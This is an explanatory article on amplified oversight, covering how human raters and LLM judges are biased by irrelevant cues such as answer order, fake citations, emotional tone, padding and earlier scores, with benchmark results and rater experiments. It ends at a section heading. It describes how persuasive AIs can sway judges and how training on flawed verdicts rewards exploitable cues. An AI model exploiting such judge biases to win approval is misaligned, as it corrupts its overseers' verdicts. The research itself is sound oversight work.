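# Human Cognitive Biases in Amplified Oversight, and Their Counterparts in LLM Judges

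## What amplified oversight is and why a judge's biases matter to it

Amplified oversight is the use of AI systems to help people judge the outputs of AI systems, including outputs that those people could not judge well alone. The outputs may be answers to questions, code, legal documents or the actions of a software agent. The judge is whoever gives the verdict on an output, often a person, who is also called a rater. A large language model (LLM) can also be the judge, and is called an LLM judge when developers have prompted or trained it to score, compare or accept outputs.

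A judging bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by something that carries no information about an output's quality, such as the order in which outputs are presented. These biases matter in AI development because developers use the verdicts to shape the model being judged.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters mark which answer they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, explains that the method is appealing because people find it easier and cheaper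 to compare answers than to write good ones themselves. The reward model then scores far more answers than any rater could read, and it tends to reward whatever the raters consistently rewarded.

A model can also supply the verdicts. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of rules, and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. The model's preferences then replace those of human raters in training. People still write the rules, which is one reason *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

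All this assumes that the judge can tell a good output from a bad one. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on Google DeepMind's research, Bridgers (2024) described a point after which humans can no longer adequately supervise what models generate. Some fields are near that point or already past it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding. Long outputs are also hard to judge. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need so long to check one that a single verdict would cost too much to collect. A rater who cannot check the substance, or is too tired to, may judge the answer by how it looks.

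Amplified oversight aims to close this gap. Shah and colleagues want a person's feedback on a single output to be as good as if that person understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Many researchers call the same field "scalable oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also from Google DeepMind, prefer "amplified" in *Human-AI Complementarity* because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight across many inputs. Checking a million easy outputs is a different problem from checking one output that nobody on a company's staff can follow.

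### The protocols, and what the judge sees first

What a judge has seen before deciding determines which biases can enter, and the main protocols differ a good deal on this point.

In **rater assistance**, a person gives the verdict with help from an AI. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built for fact-checking split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave its own verdict with a confidence score. The experimenters could show raters all of this or only some of it. A rater who sees the verdict and the score may anchor on them or simply follow them. A rater who sees only quotations has no verdict to follow, but the assistant has still chosen the quotations. Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from a model, but shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to the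 answer it scored highest.

**AI critique** is a kind of rater assistance in which an AI points out faults. In the contract example, a second AI flags a few suspect lines, and the lawyer decides whether they are flawed. The flags direct the lawyer's attention, so the lawyer may overlook a fault the AI did not flag. The lawyer may also accept a false fault because the AI described it well. Where a model also makes the final comparison, as in Constitutional AI, no person looks at the individual answer, and the model's biases enter the training data directly.

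In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a holiday planner. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters are good at choosing their strongest points, the person can decide from that one exchange without considering every possible holiday. The final judge is meant to be a person, but many experiments use a weaker LLM. Either kind of judge sees both cases, so one-sided presentation is less of a worry than with a single adviser, but order, eloquence and the judge's prior opinion can still affect the result.

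**Consultancy** removes the opponent. One AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge, again a person or a weaker LLM, decides after hearing only that side. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for debate, since it shows how a persuasive AI can sway a judge when nobody argues back. In **open consultancy**, the AI argues for whichever answer it chooses. The judge still hears only one side, but hears a case for a wrong answer only when the AI chooses one. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and a judge who defers to a capable AI will often be right, which makes the remaining errors easy to miss.

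**Hybridization** splits or combines judgements between people and AI raters. In the version that Jain and colleagues tested, an AI rater judged every item, and its verdict stood wherever its confidence was above a threshold. People judged the rest. If neither judge sees the other's verdict, the person cannot defer to the AI, but each judge's own biases remain, and no person reviews the items that the AI rater gets wrong with high confidence. A designer can also combine the two approaches by sending the uncertain items to people and giving those people an AI assistant, which makes over-reliance possible again.

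### Random error and systematic error

Judges make mistakes of two kinds, and only one of them goes away with more data. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is

r = q + b·x + e

where q is the answer's true quality, x measures some irrelevant feature such as padding, b is the number of points raters unwittingly add for each unit of that feature, and e is an accident of the moment, such as a misread line. If n independent raters score the answer and a developer averages their scores, the typical size of the accidental part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The term b·x does not shrink at all, because every rater adds it in the same direction. (A rater who is merely generous, and adds a point to everything, does no harm to a comparison. The trouble comes from features that one answer has and the other lacks.)

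Majority voting can also make judgement better or worse. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority vote strengthens weakly good judgement and makes weakly bad judgement worse. If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If a bias cuts each voter's accuracy on some type of question to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% by taking majority votes over about five ratings per sentence. The remaining errors were presumably a mixture of noise and mistakes that the raters shared, but the vote alone doesn't show how much of each there was.

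Training a reward model is also a kind of averaging. Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, because nothing in the text of an answer predicts them. A preference for padded answers doesn't cancel out, because padding is a feature of the text that predicts which answer the rater will choose. The reward model therefore learns to score padding as if it were quality.

### A small example of selection

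Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and one answer in ten ends with a confident summary that is irrelevant to its quality. The judge scores each answer at its true quality, plus 2 points if it has the summary. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Only an answer with the summary can score above 10, and it does so if its true quality is above 8. Each answer has a 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, chance of scoring above 10. The chance that no answer in a batch of N does so is 0.98^N, which falls towards zero as N grows. If any answer scores above 10, the winner must have the summary. For batches of ten or more, the share of winners with the summary is almost exactly 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^N.

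| Answers sampled (N) | Winners with the irrelevant feature | Average true quality of the winner | The same with an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 26% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 88% | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The judge's bias is the same size in every row. The rows differ only in how strongly the developer selects on the judge's scores, and this difference raises the share of answers with the feature from one in ten to nearly all.

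In this version the loss of quality is modest, and it nearly disappears with 1,000 samples, because a batch that large contains an excellent answer that also has a summary. The loss is worse if writing the summary displaces useful content and so lowers true quality by, say, one point. Answers with the summary can then reach a quality of at most 9 but a score of 11, while plain answers can reach at most 10 on both. With enough samples, the developer ends up with only summary answers of quality close to 9 and rejects better plain answers.

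Picking the top-scoring answer also favors answers that scored well through random error. Fresh raters can reveal this by scoring the chosen answer again, but if they share the first raters' bias, they will confirm the biased choice. Developers do select answers by score. Jain and colleagues, for example, used a reward model to choose which of many sampled fact-checking reports to show their raters. Reinforcement learning goes further than picking from a fixed batch, because it changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

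Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the same argument about AI systems that do safety research. They focus on tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that if training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone, because rewarding it according to flawed verdicts is enough. They do not measure the effect.

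Someone who knows the size of a bias can correct for it, which is one advantage bias has over noise. In the example, a developer who knew about the 2 points could subtract them. Shah and colleagues mention this option and a simpler one, avoiding situations in which the bias is extreme. Both depend on knowing which biases a judge has and how large they are in the protocol being used.

### Where the question came from

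Irving and Askell raised the problem in 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. They started from the idea that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so an AI would have to learn them from people's answers to many questions. People answer badly for reasons including cognitive biases, lack of expertise and limited time to think. Irving and Askell argued that machine learning alone could not show how much this matters, and that the field needed experiments on people.

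Their main worry was that debate might amplify whatever tendencies the judge brings to it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias could still reach unbiased verdicts. But a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong, and a debater's best strategy would then be to exploit that. They guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, but they called the threshold only an intuition and said they did not know which side people fall on.

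Language models could not yet hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. In one informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a technical question in front of a layperson, with one of them lying. The layperson believed the liar. The cause was a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. Letting a judge ask questions during a second debate fixed the problem. Irving and Askell closed with seven questions for social scientists:

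- How good are people as judges by default?
- Can anyone tell good judges from bad ones?
- Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
- Does training help?
- Which kinds of question do people answer best?
- Can restrictions on debate make it easier to judge?
- Do groups judge better than individuals?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Irving now works, has taken up the subject under the heading "systematic human error". The research agenda in AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes a model that knows more than its raters about the task, raters who may have help from weaker AIs, and outputs whose quality someone could in theory establish. The problem is to train the model towards good outputs even though the raters have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. AISI treats this largely as a matter of designing the rating process well, and most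 of its eight questions name a specific thing to try:

- giving more weight to verdicts in which raters are confident
- pooling the verdicts of several raters
- letting raters discuss an output before they rate it
- giving raters more time, even if they then produce fewer ratings
- looking for surface signs of trustworthiness in an AI's answer, of the kind people use to size up a human expert
- letting raters question the stronger model
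- finding the best use of weaker AI helpers, which raters may ignore or follow slavishly
- having one copy of the strong model criticise another, and testing whether people can tell which is right

In all eight, a person gives the final verdict. LLM judges now give many of the verdicts used in training, and the same arithmetic of selection applies to them.

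## What counts as a judging bias, and when a model's bias is like a human one

To correct for a bias, one must first measure it, and that means deciding which features of an answer shouldn't matter. In the standard experiment, the experimenter takes an answer the judge has already assessed, changes only one irrelevant feature, and asks for a new verdict. If verdicts shift consistently in one direction, the judge is biased for or against that feature.

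### Changing one feature at a time

For judges that give scores, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define an unbiased judge by a condition that amounts to

E[s(T(a))] = E[s(a)]

where a is an answer, s is the judge's score, and T is a change that keeps the facts and the logic, such as putting "GPT-4:" in front of the answer. On average, the change should make no difference. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, calls this property cue invariance and looks for it in a judge's explanations as well as its rankings.

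For a judge that picks between two answers, A and B, a simple model is

P(choose A) = σ(d + βx)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The variable d is the difference in merit, positive when A is better. The variable x is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The coefficient β is the size of the bias, and a judge with β = 0 ignores the feature.

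Suppose A is the better answer, and the judge picks it 60% of the time when neither answer has the feature. Then d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Let β be 0.35. If only the worse answer has the feature, the judge picks A with probability σ(0.41 − 0.35), or about 51%. If only the better answer has it, the probability is σ(0.41 + 0.35), or about 68%. When the feature appears equally often in better and worse answers, accuracy averages 59.7%, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy will see almost no change. Training can upset that balance, because it rewards a model for adding the feature to its weak answers too.

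The same β changes fewer verdicts when one answer is clearly better. A judge who is right 95% of the time without the feature is still right 93% of the time when the wrong answer has it. A test made of easy pairs can therefore make a biased judge look reliable.

The experiment is necessary because a judge's explanation can omit what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures both how often verdicts change when an experimenter swaps a label between two answers and how often the written explanation mentions the label. If verdicts change often and the explanations rarely mention the label, the stated reasons are not the real ones. In case studies from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but it also gave revised answers higher scores without mentioning the revision.

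Repeating the question doesn't reveal a bias either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged repeated items very consistently (reliability of at least 0.95), but their choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

### When the feature carries information

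The definition is easy to apply to a remark about what an author eats, but harder to apply to features that are irrelevant in some cases and useful in others.

An answer may be longer because it contains more content or because it is padded. In the formula, extra content changes d and padding changes only x, but a correlation between length and verdicts does not separate the two effects. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 in all 21 judges. This is reassuring, but it cannot show how the judges would treat padding, because the study did not add any. To test that properly, researchers need to pad an answer without improving it and check that people still find it equally good. Xu and colleagues ran such a check on their rewrites for length and tone.

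An earlier score is harder to classify. Suppose a previous reviewer gave an essay 9, and a new judge would have given it 6. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is 7.5, so moving to 7.5 is reasonable. Moving to 8.5 gives the earlier score too much weight. If the judge knows that the 9 was drawn at random, any movement toward it is a bias. An experimenter who plants a false score without telling the judge can show that the judge used the score, but not that using it was unreasonable.

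Deference to an adviser raises the same problem with higher stakes. Take an AI adviser that is right 75% of the time on two-option questions and a human rater who is right 55% of the time alone. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Right where the adviser is right (75 questions) | Right where the adviser is wrong (25 questions) | Total right |
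|---|---|---|---|
| Rater judges alone | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Rater always defers | 75 | 0 | 75 |

Always deferring raises accuracy by 20 points, and it is rational if the rater knows nothing more about each question. Even where the two disagree, the adviser is right about 71% of the time, and the rater should overrule it only when more than 75% sure of a different answer. The adviser's verdict is informative, so following it is not in itself a judging bias. But a rater who always defers catches none of the adviser's 25 errors, which makes deferring worthless as oversight. Strictly, over-reliance means deferring on questions where the rater would have judged better alone.

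For this reason, accuracy and error detection need separate figures. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measure the **harmful flip rate**, which is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that a cue turns wrong, and the **helpful flip rate**, which is the share of its wrong verdicts that the cue corrects. The rater who always defers has a harmful flip rate of 25% and a helpful flip rate of 75%.

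Brown and colleagues measured both rates in LLM judges that could use tools to inspect an AI agent's work. Each judge assessed an item three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with a note claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful rate to 5%, but it also cut the helpful rate to 12%. At the original rates, the note would raise the overall accuracy of any judge that was right less than 62.5% of the time without it. Reporting only accuracy would then make the note look like an improvement, even though it overturned 18% of correct verdicts.

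Flip rates of this kind can only be calculated when the right answer is known. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses a simpler rate that counts every changed verdict and so measures how stable a judge is rather than how often it is correct.

### Four grades of likeness

The claim that LLM judges share human biases can mean at least four things. Each takes different evidence to establish and has different uses.

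- **Same direction.** The same change pushes people and models the same way, so β has the same sign for both. That is enough to predict that adding a model's vote to a person's will not cancel the bias. The model's bias could still be far smaller or far larger.
- **Similar size.** People and models shift by about the same amount on the same items. A correction worked out on one could then serve for the other, at least on similar material.
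- **Same conditions.** Whatever strengthens or weakens the bias in people, such as a more confident source or a closer contest between the answers, does the same in models. A match here allows predictions about new settings. It still doesn't say why the bias occurs.
- **Same mechanism.** One kind of process produces the bias in both. Only this would give a reason, before any testing, to expect that a remedy aimed at the process in people would also work on models.

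Some critics object to the whole comparison. Psychologists coined "cognitive bias" for systematic departures from rationality in human judgement, so applying the term to a language model seems to assume that the model has cognition, which is the point in dispute. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether language models have minds, replies in part that models reproduce human biases, which suggests that they use at least functionally similar heuristics.

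One of its examples is the Moses illusion. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often gave the same answer, apparently because they matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking the name. People and models err in the same direction, with much the same trigger, but they may not make the error by the same process.

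*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of such biases, is more cautious. It uses the term only for behaviour that functions like a human bias, and attributes that behaviour to statistical correlations in training data rather than to heuristics shaped by evolution and limited resources. This seems the safer usage. The difference in cause counts against claims of a shared mechanism, but does not affect the other three grades, because they concern only behaviour.

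There is some evidence about the mechanism of bias in models, but nobody has a matching measurement from people. Xu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three open models while they scored answers, and found that irrelevant cues shifted this activity in particular directions. Shifting the activity in one of these directions reproduced the biased scores on answers without the cues, and shifting it the opposite way restored normal scores on answers with them. Shifts of the same size in random directions had less than a tenth of the effect. This shows that activity along these directions can cause the bias, though the bias may also arise in other ways.

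A model can also pick up a bias by reading about it, which is probably not how people acquire theirs. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen scientific reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models then showed loss aversion themselves, even when the text called it a bias, and they showed more of it when the report described a stronger effect.

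*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that models amplify human bias and that the problem intensifies from one generation to the next. This claim is about social and cognitive biases in general, and it may hold for some of them. It does not hold for every bias of LLM judges, because the effect of answer order has fallen sharply since 2024.

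### How CoBBLEr and CALM build their tests

Two benchmarks catalogue judging biases. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier one, CoBBLEr, which covers six biases. Sixteen models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, answered 50 questions and then compared each other's answers in pairs, with every pair shown in both orders.

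Three of the tests count how often a model picks the same position in both orders, the longer answer, or its own answer. A fourth checks whether its choices change when real model names replace neutral labels. The other two add a sentence to the prompt, either a false claim about popular opinion, such as that 85% of people believe one system is better, or an irrelevant statement, such as that a system likes to eat oranges and apples. Koo and colleagues compared the results with random choice, which would favour the system named in the added sentence in both orders about 25% of the time.

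ChatGPT followed the false majority opinion in 86% of cases and GPT-4 in none. In a smaller trial, crowd workers followed it in 47% of cases and favoured the system mentioned in the pointless remark in 35%. Vicuna's figures were 81% and 78%. The crowd workers and Vicuna both exceeded the 25% baseline, Vicuna by much more.

The tests for length and self-preference are weaker, because they observe choices without changing anything. GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of cases, but it may well have written the best ones. Koo and colleagues recognised this problem and checked quality with an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. All the models scored nearly the same, but a measure that barely separates GPT-4 from models a fraction of its size is probably too coarse to show whether GPT-4's answers were better.

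CALM, the framework that Ye and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, relies much more on deliberate changes. It covers twelve biases. Nine concern the material in front of the judge:

- the order of the answers
- padding
- the names of well-known models
- a claimed majority
- a distracting remark
- broken reasoning
- fake citations
- emotional tone
- the stated identity of an author

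The other three concern the judge's reasoning, how it treats its own answers, and how it reacts to learning that an answer is a revision.

Most tests start from a pair of answers in which one is known to be better. Fixed templates supply cues such as "90% believe that R1 is better", and a language model writes the cues that depend on the answer's content. To test padding, for example, it lengthens an answer under instructions not to go beyond the scope of the original. The main result is the **robustness rate**:

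RR = (verdicts that stay the same after the change) / (all verdicts)

Ye and colleagues also sent unchanged prompts twice and recorded how often the two verdicts matched, which they call the consistency rate. This rate is the baseline for measuring the effect of a change to the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when model names appeared and 85.6% when nothing changed, so the first figure is not evidence of a bias.

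Of the six judges tested, all models from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 was generally the most robust, but it kept only 61% of its verdicts after a claim about majority opinion. ChatGPT kept 57% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

### CALM's tests on the judges of October 2026

Those models are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most are LLMs fine-tuned for the purpose. They could make automated judging far more common because the typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict.

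Lukassen and colleagues fixed two weaknesses in CALM. Its released data always showed the better answer first, which would have made a judge biased toward the first answer look accurate, so they shuffled the order. CALM also put most cues on the worse answer, where a judge biased against the cue would always look robust, so they tested citations and padding on the better answer as well.

Their main measure is the excess, the consistency rate minus the robustness rate. It is the share of verdicts that change because of the cue, beyond those that change when the judge sees the same prompt again. They call the excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 verdicts per 100. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts, with the lowest and highest judge in each group of current models.

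| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
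| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak model's on the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Remark about food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Author's identity, six minority or disadvantaged groups | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Author's identity, "software engineer" | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |
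| Broken reasoning in the better answer (flaws overlooked) | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

The five LLM judges of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The best-known bias, the effect of order, has almost disappeared from their verdicts. The typed decision models still have it, although every prompt instructed the judge to ignore order. Yet the newer LLM judges are not less biased overall. Averaged over the twelve tests, the median judge among them changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, against 8.7 for GPT-4o. They now react most to tone, citations and padding, which count against an answer.

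The citation results look much like the worked example with a negative β. The median LLM judge of 2026 was 67% accurate without a fake citation, 89% accurate with one on the worse answer, and 31% accurate with one on the better answer. Those shifts correspond to a β of about −1.4 and −1.5, roughly four times the size of the example's. The judge was mostly picking whichever answer had no citation, so the rise to 89% doesn't reflect better judgement.

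Whether this is a bias depends on the hard cases above. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the citations were invented and some were implausible, so a judge may have been right to distrust answers containing them. Emotional rewrites may also have made good answers less clear. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 30%, and it is unclear how much of that fall comes from tone alone. Padding is also arguable, because a reader may reasonably prefer the more concise of two correct answers. Tests that leave the wording of both answers unchanged are cleaner, and the current LLM judges do well on them.

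Outside the two tests with the largest effects, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that the typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9, as the formula predicts for close calls. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts, so a developer cannot rely on low confidence as a warning. A claimed majority of 90% also swayed all of these models more than a majority of 60%. To show likeness in conditions, someone would have to vary the majority in the same way for people.

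A cue can bias a model's probability without changing its verdict. In the tests of order, majority opinion, tone and citations on the worse answer, there were about a fifth of prompts on which the median typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. If a developer uses that probability as a reward, the bias still affects training.

Fine-tuning can apparently add a bias that the original model hardly had. Claiming majority support changed 6 of every 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 of every 100 by two typed decision models built on it. Even so, the two kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, and the prompts' effects on each had a correlation of 0.95. Either some items are hard for any model, or some rewrites change more than the intended feature. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that distinguishing these explanations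 would require human verdicts on the same items, which they did not collect.

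## Anchoring on earlier scores, suggestions and order

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement toward a value or suggestion the judge has already seen. In oversight, the anchor might be a label that an AI has filled in for a rater, or a score from an earlier round of review left in an LLM judge's prompt.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, so about 36% of the difference carried over into the estimates.

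Measuring how far each anchor moved people's estimates requires a comparison group that saw no anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of such a group's estimates. Some experiments with AI suggestions have no such group, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust toward a plausible answer, and stop too early. The anchor can also be a number people work out themselves. Students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250. The median was 512 in a group that saw the same numbers in ascending order and so began with smaller products. The correct answer is 40,320.

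The main rival explanation is the selective accessibility model. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates it with the question of whether Germany's mean annual temperature is higher or lower than 20°C. People test the idea that it is 20°C, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as hot summer days. Those facts are still fresh when people make their own estimate, so it comes out too high.

Neither explanation covers all the evidence, so several processes probably contribute. If adjustment takes effort, tired people should anchor more, and *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people with depleted mental resources did adjust less. However, *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment. People also anchor when they estimate proportions by eye. *Perceptual anchoring effects* treats this as a challenge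 to selective accessibility, because the task doesn't require people to recall examples.

Another explanation is that people expect an experimenter to mention only sensible numbers. Consistent with this, a few experiments found no anchoring when the anchor was obviously random, such as the roll of a die. This matters for oversight because a rater has good reason to think that an AI's suggestion is informative.

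Personality and ability tests don't predict well which raters will resist an anchor. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that intelligence, reflectiveness and basic personality traits accounted for only a small part of the differences in how susceptible people were to anchoring.

### Anchors, evidence, framing and order

An earlier score can be evidence as well as an anchor. As with the two essay reviewers, it can be reasonable to move part of the way toward it, and the bias is only the movement beyond what that evidence justifies.

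Framing changes how facts are described without changing the facts. People prefer a policy that saves 200 of 600 lives to one that lets 400 die, although the two are identical. Telling a judge that an essay is a revised draft is also a kind of framing, because it suggests something about the essay without proposing a score.

A judge may favour whichever of two answers comes first, or whichever comes second. Only the answers' positions change, with no suggested value or new description, so researchers test for this bias differently.

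Anchors can change people's estimates without changing their decisions. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' judgements of a risk but not their choice of treatment. Holding the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the bias. A judge who only accepts or rejects outputs may likewise be less affected than one who scores them, except when the score is close to the cut-off.

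### People who check an AI's labels

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on raters who check AI suggestions, with 2,784 participants recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, such as a company's emissions for 2020, with the words "according to the AI", and participants decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell.

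They varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Participants who rejected a figure either had to supply the right one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Participants averaged 66% to 68%, while someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43% and someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%.

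Those who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. Beck and colleagues interpret the lower rejection rate as people avoiding work, and suggest having one group of raters flag errors and another correct them.

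The quality of the first three suggestions made no measurable difference to how people responded to the next seven. If people had anchored on their first impression of the AI, three errors in a row should have made them more suspicious. The bonus had no consistent effect either.

Attitudes to AI were a better predictor. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes. The more sceptical half caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like those favourable to AI. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making raters more sceptical would make them more accurate.

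The kind of error affected detection far more than anything Beck and colleagues varied. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the accounting rules. On one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants did. Every participant saw suggestions, so some of these mistakes may reflect how hard the tables were, and the results don't establish that suggestions mislead people most where they cannot check them.

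Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group that saw no suggestions. Their 410 annotators labelled quotations from community conversations. The main test used 200 quotations about health and vaccines in New York, and five people labelled each one for themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted options on the form.

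Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B also had a strong effect, raising the majority's overlap with that model to 65%. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

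Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same both times. A developer who has people check a model's work and then grades the model against their answers may therefore overestimate its performance considerably.

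The labels had no objectively correct answers, so some of the shift could be an improvement. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people overlooked in a long list. But the suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The number of quotations labeled with one reason for getting vaccinated, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19.

The effect may be weaker where a suggestion is easy to edit. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark events in video clips and label them normal or abnormal. When an AI had marked the events first, annotators agreed with each other more and worked 23% faster, but the variety of their labels hardly changed. The AI seems to have mainly influenced where they placed the start and end of an event. A study this small could easily have missed a subtler effect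 on the labels.

### Earlier scores in an LLM judge's prompt

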